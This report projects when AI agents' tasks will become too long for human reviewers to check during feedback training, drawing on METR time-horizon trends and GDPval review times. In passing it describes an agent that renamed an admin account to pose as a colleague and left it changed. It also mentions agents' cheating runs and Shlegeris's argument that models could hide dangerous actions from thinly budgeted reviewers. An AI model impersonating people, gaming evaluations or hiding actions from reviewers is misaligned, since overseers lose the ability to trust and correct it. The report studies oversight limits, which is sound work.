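# Projecting when AI agents' tasks will become too long for humans to evaluate

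## What is being projected, and why training depends on human checking

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose what to do next. Companies train agents partly by having a person, or something standing in for a person, score their work, and the training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. Scoring is quick for a task that would take a person ten minutes, but scoring one that would take a skilled person a month could take days to do properly, and training has usually required many thousands of scores.

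The length of tasks that agents can complete has been growing roughly exponentially, while the supply of expert hours for checking grows about as fast as companies can hire and pay experts. If both trends hold, and if longer work takes longer to check, having people check whole pieces of agent work will eventually cost more than a developer would accept. Nobody appears to have published an authoritative forecast of when this will happen, so the date has to be calculated from the growth in task length, the time each check takes, the number of checks training needs, and the budget.

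### From a judgement to a change in behaviour

Feedback-based training uses judgements of a model's work to reinforce some of its behaviour and discourage the rest. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a developer wants to improve a coding agent and asks it to add a feature to an existing code base. The agent writes code, runs tests in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer where mistakes do no harm) and submits its change. This attempt, from instruction to final product, is called a run. The full record of a run, including every action, tool result and piece of written reasoning, is called its trajectory.

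A reviewer then judges the run. According to a commenter on Buck Shlegeris's essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the reviewer of a code change has to know what the change should do, understand the relevant parts of the code base and the tests the agent added, rate the work, and decide whether it does active harm, such as opening a security hole. Reading the trajectory can help. The verdict becomes a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the actions in high-reward runs more likely and those in low-reward runs less likely, and the cycle repeats with the next task.

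Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes the training objective as a quantity to maximise:

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for what it writes have moved from where they began. The developer sets β to control how much movement to allow. The penalty limits how far the model can move to raise a flawed score, but all the information about what good work is comes through the reward.

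People cannot score every run that the algorithm generates, so developers usually put a reward model in between. Labellers look at two outputs for the same task and pick the better one. The reward model, itself a language model with a final layer that produces a single number, learns to give the preferred output the higher score. The standard version assumes that the chance of a judge preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

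P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises an output's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The reward model can then score new outputs without human involvement.

The human effort behind this used to be modest. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became the template, Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, though they overlap so heavily that they provide much less information than 36 separate ones. Ranking was efficient because the answers were short. If an agent run takes three hours to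 examine, ranking nine runs takes 27 hours for a single prompt.

Some training needs no human judgement. Since 2024, developers have made heavy use of tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Human judgement matters most for work whose quality no available test can settle. For such work, a reward model extends people's judgements to many more runs, but it learned what good work looks like from the cases they examined. If those cases were all short, the developer is relying on the reward model to generalise to long ones.

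A judge can score the finished product or the steps that led to it. In the coding example, judging the product means checking whether the feature works and the code is acceptable, while judging the steps means checking whether each edit and test made sense at the time. Reward models can be trained on either kind of judgement. An outcome reward model learns from a single label of right or wrong for the whole attempt, which doesn't record mistakes that left the answer correct. A process reward model learns from a label of correct, neutral or incorrect on every step.

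Longer tasks make product-only feedback less useful. If an agent takes 500 actions and the feature fails, the algorithm has one low number to spread over all 500, most of which may have been fine. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found complaints throughout the literature that a single reward at the end grows sparser and noisier per step as the number of steps rises. Feedback on steps helps, and it can arrive before a long run has finished (*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 2026), but it takes much more human labelling. The reference experiment, on mathematics problems, found that supervising each step clearly beat supervising the final answer, and it used 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that no agent developer could collect that many for each task. Longer tasks therefore push developers towards the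 feedback that takes the most human time.

Some questions about an agent's work cannot be answered by inspecting the finished product. One is whether the agent harmed a human at some point in a long trajectory, since it could have done so and still delivered a working feature. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, lists this question in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) among the judgements that developers could still buy from paid labellers at the time.

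### Task length, run length and checking time

"A long task" can mean three different things, and a projection that mixes them up will be wrong by a large factor.

Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. The research organisation METR uses it to measure AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays professionals to attempt each task, takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The professionals come to each task with little background, as a new hire would, so someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

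A 40-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent's own run is usually shorter. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. At four times human speed, an agent would finish a 40-hour task in ten hours. The length of the agent's runs also constrains training, and would do so even if checking took no effort. *KLong* (2026) reports runs of more than 12 hours, long enough to make reinforcement learning on complete runs infeasible, so it cuts runs off early and raises the time limit in stages.

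The amount of text an agent produces also bears little relation to either clock. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business and a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading 20 million tokens once would take about 1,000 hours. No reviewer would read it all, so checking a run nearly always means checking the product and a selection from the trajectory.

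Checking time is the number of hours a competent person needs to judge one run well enough to train on the judgement. Neither task length nor run length determines it. A 40-hour task might produce a program whose output a reviewer can confirm in twenty minutes, or a redesigned security system that the reviewer would have to partly rebuild before trusting it. Checking time also depends on whether the work can be divided. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. The checking could be divided in the same way. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before, so a reviewer has to learn that history too.

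In this report, the time horizon is always measured in human working hours. Chen and colleagues use "horizon" differently, for the number of sequential decisions a task requires. They distinguish this from context length, the amount of text a model can attend to at once.

### The crossover date and the ways checking can fail

Let N be the number of runs that a developer selects for human judgement in one round of training, C the checking time for a run at the current time horizon, and B the evaluation budget in expert hours. The crossover date is the first date on which

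N × C > B

For example, if a developer has 10,000 hours for people to check 2,000 runs, it can spend five hours on each run. The crossover comes when tasks at the time horizon need more than five hours to check. After that, people can no longer check every selected run in full, but the developer can judge fewer runs, train on shorter tasks, or hand the judging to something other than a person. The crossover date depends partly on policy, since the developer chooses N, the number of runs to check.

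Human checking can fail because it takes too long as well as because it costs too much. Fifty reviewers working 40 hours a week would need five weeks for those 10,000 hours. By then the developer may have updated the model many times, so the verdicts would describe behaviour it no longer shows. Shlegeris separates throughput problems (too few judgements for a given budget) from latency problems (judgements that come too late), and notes that latency hurts any training in which the model learns continuously from its own recent runs. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but does little to speed up the review of a single run that takes one person two weeks to understand.

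The work may also be too hard for the judges to understand, so that they couldn't tell good from bad however long they had. The projection leaves this failure out because it covers labor and calendar time, which can be measured in hours and weeks, and nobody has a comparable measure for the limits of understanding.

There is a decent argument that the volume of AI actions will limit human checking before reviewers' understanding does. Shlegeris reasons that a developer has to oversee so many actions that it will spend only a small part of its budget on each, which limits how subtle a fault reviewers can catch. Some actions might be so subtle that even the whole budget would not be enough, which would make checking them effectively impossible. But Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from early models that are not far above human intelligence. He finds it implausible that such a model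 could hide a dangerous action from reviewers with the entire project budget, but very plausible that it could hide one from reviewers with an ordinary allowance. He also notes that if larger models learn more from each judgement, developers may buy far fewer judgements and spend far more on each. That would delay the point at which volume becomes the limit and leave more time for understanding to fail first.

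Anthropic's experience fits the argument so far. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that people could still read and understand what the company's models produced, but that its model Claude was already doing most of the reading of transcripts. This is weak evidence of a limit on human checking, since a laboratory may hand work to a model simply because the model is cheaper.

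### Leike's picture

Leike (2023) made the general argument earlier, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, using a graph of task difficulty against AI progress. Models can do harder tasks as AI progresses, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress". Leike expected RLHF to start failing where models' abilities pass that limit. His example was a model that writes an entire code base. So much software has bugs because people are poor at finding all of them, and they would miss subtle ones in the model's code too.

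Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields: a spectator can see who won a match, and a buyer can choose a good phone without being able to build one. People can therefore judge harder tasks than they can do, and help from other models may let them judge harder ones still. But there is still a limit to what they can judge. Leike said that although people could be paid to make the judgements in 2024, "eventually that won't be true anymore".

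Researchers at OpenAI had a small model label data and trained a much larger model on the labels, as a stand-in for people supervising something more capable than themselves. The large model did noticeably better than its supervisor on a range of language tasks, but barely better on reward modelling, the task that matters for RLHF. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, with the caveat that people are not small models and the argument rests on analogy.

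The graph has no units or dates and doesn't specify how fast the models' line climbs, so no observation could show that the crossing is late. By Leike's account, people could still follow the models' work three years after the talk. The graph is consistent with this, but it would have been equally consistent with the opposite.

A projection has to measure difficulty in hours of task length, AI progress in calendar months, and the limit on evaluation in the checking hours a developer can pay for. Each of these substitutes changes the claim. A one-page mathematical argument may be harder to judge than a week of routine programming. The limit in Leike's picture is human ability, whereas a company can raise its checking budget. The crossover could therefore arrive while people still understand everything they have time to read. If a developer keeps postponing it by spending more, its reviewers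 might stop understanding the work before the crossover arrives.

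## How fast the tasks agents can complete are getting longer

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The main evidence on task length comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes its method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. In one three-second task, a person picks the shell script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every task, so nobody has to judge the result.

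Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They nearly always succeeded at the single-step tasks, but only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer ones succeeded. METR had no timings for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated how long those would take. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance.

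The curve that METR fits for each agent is logistic, falling smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task length and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Only the ratio of t to h matters, which is the same as fitting the curve to the logarithm of human time. Going from one hour to two therefore changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

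METR estimated, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's 80% figure of 25 minutes. For the curve to give an 80% chance at 25 minutes, (25 / 137)^β must equal one quarter, so β is about 0.81. The same curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

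Tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for an agent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is an average over tasks like these, and the agent has close to an even chance of success on few of them.

A developer that wants more reliable work can use the 80% horizon instead. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 days for 50% horizons. Agents therefore reach a given task length later when the required success rate is higher.

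### The doubling time from 2019 to 2026

To estimate a doubling time, METR takes the horizon of each leading model and fits a straight line to its logarithm against the model's release date:

log₂(horizon) = a + (release date) / D

D is the doubling time, and the constant a sets the height of the line. Two models are enough for a rough estimate of D. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings, in 74 months, an average of one doubling every 6.3 months.

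Using all 12 leading models, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about 6.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which meant drawing new samples of task families, tasks and attempts from their data 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. An unusually hard sample of tasks lowers every model's horizon together, which moves the line down without tilting it much. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

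Growth seemed to be speeding up even then. On the longer tasks alone, horizons grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than over the whole period, and the models of 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a LessWrong post (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. The two estimates for 2024 differ by six weeks, as one should expect when the trend depends on a handful of releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up, on three measures that draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Developers had focused their training on both fields, where programs can check the answers.

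In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, made a prediction that shows how quickly such extrapolations can go wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's interview with one of the method's creators, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. On 14 January, Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

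Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after its predecessor, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra had dropped the forecast. With ten months of the year left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and now guessed a horizon of more than 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate was thin evidence by itself, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also looked at the results on the 19 test tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

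By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, but in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set. In June, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways. It got 11.3 hours (5 to 40) when it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

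*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next major update, published on 20 November 2026. It used tasks that would take people far longer than those in the older set. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, and says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.4-fold at the rate in the 2025 paper. Faisal gives no confidence interval for the doubling time or the work-week figure, and adds that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

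Going from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 takes about 4.4 doublings in 19 months, or one every 4.3 months. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, but it is much closer to the new rate than to one doubling every seven months. Forty hours is also at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and far below the March guess, which was about tasks like those in METR's older set. The January forecast was probably too low, but the March guess that corrected it may turn out to be too high.

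### Work that a program cannot score

All of these horizons come from automatically scored tasks, but the November report also included some work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had begun using such material by September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release (METR, 2026). One task used a collection of rated conceptual arguments, and another was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

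Models are improving at this work too. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has only a few tasks of this sort, and ratings against a bar can't be converted into hours, so nobody can yet estimate a doubling time from these results.

Earlier results suggest that messier work lowers the horizon but may not slow its growth. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work harder than a test, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their success rose at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. METR has since found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting levels.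 It also found that agents do substantially worse when graders assess their work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that growth is slower too. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. In Faisal's summary, the task length at which agents succeeded 80% of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend would predict.

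The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam had no direct METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An 80% threshold is also unreliable on real work, because if a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague to satisfy, even a perfect agent barely reaches 80% at any length. Four months is also a short period for estimating growth. Still, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original ones, so Naam is probably right that the horizons differ in length, though it is much less clear whether their growth rates differ.

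Kwa and colleagues found another reason for the gap in a smaller experiment, in which they gave agents and outside contractors a few real issues from METR's code base. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers, and the agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A 40-hour horizon measured in newcomers' hours could therefore correspond to two to eight hours of a maintainer's work. A developer that compares agents' task lengths with the hours its own experts spend on review has to account for this difference.

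### How sound the scale is

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) asked whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time increases. They used the same curve for all 26 models.

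The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In that flat range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's curve did.

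Leading models crossed the flat stretch between about 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of around four minutes, and early 2025. Some of the apparent speed-up in those years may have come from the scale rather than the models. The scale does not explain later growth, because horizons kept doubling quickly on the steeper part of the curve beyond 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their analysis does not show that the line stays straight at task lengths for which METR had little data.

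The human completion times are the other weak point. METR treats the average time of the successful attempts as the exact length of a task, even where only a few people tried it. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the 228 tasks have a time estimated by an expert rather than measured, and Cotra notes that this is more common among long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post of 29 November, accounted for the uncertainty in these times at every step of the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

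The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase makes sense because an average of successes leaves out people who ran out of time, and they would have needed longer than those who finished.

The doubling time is robust because the trend is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon is 2.3 times too short, and the line moves up without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such an error. The long tasks would then take a typical professional longer than METR estimates, and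 horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. Only METR has the data to test this.

### Reading the curve as a failure rate

A horizon can also be read as a statement about how often agents make fatal mistakes. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each hour of a task, as measured in human time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The time horizon is then a half-life:

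chance of success = 2^(−t / h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This reading is attractive because it explains why long tasks are hard by the greater number of chances to fail, without assuming that they contain harder steps.

The formula also makes a prediction about the 80% horizon, which should be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon for every agent. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter, and for GPT-5 the ratio is 5.5. Real success rates therefore fall more gradually than a constant failure rate allows. Gus Hamilton has explored a version in which the rate changes as the task goes on, which adds a second parameter:

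chance of success = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

When k is below 1, the failure rate falls over the course of a task. GPT-5's two horizons fit a k of about 0.67. The resulting curve matches METR's logistic curve at those horizons, 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, and stays fairly close to it on somewhat longer tasks. On an eight-hour task, the logistic curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success, and the curve with the falling failure rate gives it 20%. The difference matters more on very long tasks. At 40 hours, the logistic curve gives 9% and the other gives 1%.

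Telling the two curves apart would require many 40-hour tasks with reliable measurements of how long they take humans, and the longest tasks in METR's older set took about 30 hours. Very short tasks could in principle help too, because the curves imply 99% horizons for GPT-5 of about 29 and 14 seconds. But METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

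Even a perfect fit would not identify the cause. Agents might become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task. Alternatively, the failure rate might be constant within each task but differ between tasks. Agents would then succeed mainly at the long tasks with low failure rates, and the average curve would flatten in the same way. GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, which suggests that differences between tasks matter a lot. But METR's horizon data record only whether each run succeeded, not when a failed run went wrong, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

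### Dates for a work month and a work year

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait until agents reach a longer task length is:

months to wait = D × log₂(target length / current horizon)

Kwa and colleagues count a work month as 167 hours. Reaching that from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would take 6.5 doublings, or until the end of 2028 at 6.8 months per doubling. Kwa and colleagues' own extrapolation gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

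The November 2026 figures make the projected date earlier. From 40 hours on 20 November 2026, task length would have to double about twice to reach a work month and between five and six times to reach a work year of 2,000 hours. The table shows the dates implied by the newly reported rate and by the rate in the 2025 paper.

| Doubling time | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
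| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 6.8 months | January 2028 | February 2030 |

Both dates for a horizon of one work month are earlier than the 2025 paper's range. That range reflected the trend up to early 2025, after which horizons grew faster.

The choice of doubling time moves the work-year date by a year and a half. Errors in the starting horizon matter less: an error of ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves the dates by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower. Requiring 80% success shortens horizons by a factor of four to six, which delays the dates by seven to nine months at the faster rate. The kind of work makes the largest difference. If agents' horizon on everyday company work is 33 times shorter, as Naam calculates for OpenAI, that work lags by five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower. The lag is longer if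 the horizon for that work also grows more slowly.

Published error bands cover few of these possibilities. The bootstrap measures how much the line would move if METR had drawn different tasks or the agents' attempts had turned out differently. It treats the human times as exact, the tasks as representative of the work that matters, and the growth as exponential. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that differences between test tasks and real work, and future changes in the trend, affect their dates.

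METR chose an exponential mostly for practical reasons. It fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A curve that eventually levels off would be hard to fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. Growth could also speed up with each doubling. In a comment on METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, someone writing as one of the paper's authors says they left this out as too speculative, because nobody could say whether the speed-up should be 10% or 20% per doubling.

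That choice makes a large difference over a few doublings. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, agents' time horizon would reach a work year in March 2028, four months earlier than at a constant rate. If each takes 20% less time, it would get there in December 2027. Under these assumptions the horizon becomes infinite after 36 and 18 months respectively, so the formula cannot be right for long.

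Some evidence suggests that AI progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays a METR report of 5 November on Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. With less confidence, it attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. The estimate covers one company and uses the Epoch index rather than time horizons, so it does not give a new doubling time, but it makes a constant doubling time harder to assume for the next several years.

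A horizon of a work year may also not be comparable to a horizon of an hour. Cotra points out that one person usually has to do a one-hour debugging task from start to finish, whereas a team would normally split up a year-long software project. Agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage such a project in pieces, but Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. A work year of software might then count as only a few weeks.

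## How long a person needs to check a finished task

Longer tasks bring the crossover date closer only if they also take longer to check. If a reviewer could judge a month of work as quickly as an hour of it, the time horizon could keep doubling without taking any more of reviewers' time. How fast checking time grows with task length affects the date about as much as the doubling time does, but researchers have measured it far less.

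### The checking ratio and the checking exponent

The checking ratio is checking time divided by task length. If a reviewer needs two hours to judge work that would take a skilled person eight, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio measured on eight-hour tasks need not hold for 80-hour ones, though. The simplest formula that lets it change is a power law:

C(H) = C1 × (H / H1)^b

C(H) is the time a person needs to check a finished task of length H, and C1 is the checking time measured at a reference length H1. Each doubling of task length multiplies checking time by 2^b, where b is the checking exponent.

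At b = 0, checking takes the same time regardless of task length. This would fit work that a reviewer can confirm in one step, such as a program that has to produce a known output. At b = 0.5, a task four times as long takes twice as long to check, so the checking ratio halves. Long tasks might behave this way if they contain a lot of routine work that a reviewer can skim. At b = 1, checking time grows in proportion to task length, so the ratio stays the same. Above 1, the ratio rises with length. This could happen if a reviewer has to check both the parts of the work and how they fit together, since going from 10 parts to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

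An exponent above 1 cannot last forever on tasks with a definite answer, because a reviewer can always redo the task and compare the results, which limits the checking ratio to roughly 1. Some people already check this way. *HANSEL* (2026) timed people checking a web agent's answers, and in 23.8% of first moves they went straight to a browser and redid the task without using the agent's answer. Open-ended work has no such limit, because a reviewer who redesigns a security system, for example, still has to decide which of the two designs is better.

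The exponent b also determines how fast checking time grows. If the time horizon doubles every D months, the time needed to check a task at the horizon doubles every D / b months. With the newly reported doubling time of 3.6 months, checking time doubles every 3.6 months if b = 1 and every 7.2 months if b = 0.5.

### What GDPval measured

The best source for C1 is GDPval, a benchmark on which OpenAI compares AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks collected from experts with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them as a "gold subset", in which the mean completion time is 9.5 hours, the median is 5 hours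 and the range is half an hour to 100 hours.

Experts in the relevant occupation graded the gold subset. They read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled products, and justified their rankings in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Dividing one hour of checking by seven hours of work gives a checking ratio of about 0.14.

The paper's appendix implies a higher ratio of 0.27. OpenAI's monitoring software recorded that experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a given question, and Patwardhan and colleagues compare this with 404 minutes to do the task. Both review times may be right, because three experts graded each product and every model made three products per task, so graders probably returned to questions whose files they had already read. If so, part of the checking time is spent learning the task, which a reviewer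 has to do only once. The ratio would then be nearer to one seventh if a developer asks the same person to compare many runs of one task, and about a quarter if every judgement involves a new task.

The task times are less certain than the review times, because experts reported them from memory and other experts corrected them. The 404-minute (6.7-hour) figure also differs from the 9.5-hour mean that the same paper gives for the same subset. The ratio of review time to task time is between 0.11 and 0.27, depending on which averages are used.

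Even these ratios limit how much time an agent can save. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from GDPval's numbers that a professional who reviews everything GPT-5 produces could work at most 3.6 times as fast as one without AI, even if nothing needed fixing.

### Why one seventh is probably too low

GDPval's graders saw finished products and never had to judge how a model had made them. With an agent, how the work was done can matter a lot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never changed the account's name back. Anyone could see that the task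 had failed, but a grader looking only for the repository would have had no reason to check the account.

Finding such a fault can mean reading most of the trajectory. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. In the median run, the original fault came 18% of the way through. They left out seven trajectories of more than 200,000 characters because nobody reads that much in one pass. At six characters per word and 250 words a minute, reading 200,000 characters takes more than two hours, which is longer than a first review in GDPval.

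GDPval's experts also disagreed often. Two of them gave the same verdict 71% of the time, whereas tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement if there were no ties. Suppose that one product in each pair really is better and that each expert independently identifies it with probability p. The chance that two experts agree is then

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 71% when p is about 82%. On that assumption, nearly one verdict in five is wrong. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, but three first reviews of 109 minutes add up to 327 minutes, four-fifths of the time it takes to do the task. The calculation probably overstates the errors, because graders also considered style and layout, on which experts can reasonably differ. A developer can train on noisy verdicts too, as long as it collects enough of them. It can therefore pay for accuracy with longer reviews or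 with more reviews, but both use expert hours.

GDPval's tasks were also easier to check than much real work. The requests gave the full context and avoided proprietary software and unwritten knowledge, and graders could compare the model's product with a professional's. A developer training an agent on new tasks would often have nothing to compare its work with. The graders also had to write justifications, which a developer that wanted only a preference could skip. But the time saved is unlikely to offset the time needed to review the agent's trajectory, which the graders did not see, so one seventh is best treated as a lower bound for checking an agent's run.

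### Grading research and reviewing code

For *PaperBench*, another OpenAI benchmark, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which takes an expert at least several days per paper. They found that grading a single attempt could take an expert tens of hours.

Much of that time came from the level of detail. The graders worked through lists of requirements, 8,316 in all or about 416 per paper, each small enough for someone who knew the paper to check within 15 minutes. At the full 15 minutes each, grading one attempt would take 104 hours. Writing each list also took an expert several full days, and agreeing on the final version with one of the paper's authors took weeks. All attempts at the same paper can share a list, but a developer training on thousands of different tasks would need thousands of lists.

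This is hard to turn into a checking ratio because nobody in the study fully replicated a paper. Starace and colleagues had people who held or were studying for machine-learning PhDs try to replicate some of the same papers, and on three of them the best attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work. If grading such an attempt took 20 hours, the ratio would be about 0.4, well above GDPval's. A complete replication would take longer than 48 hours, though, so its ratio could be lower.

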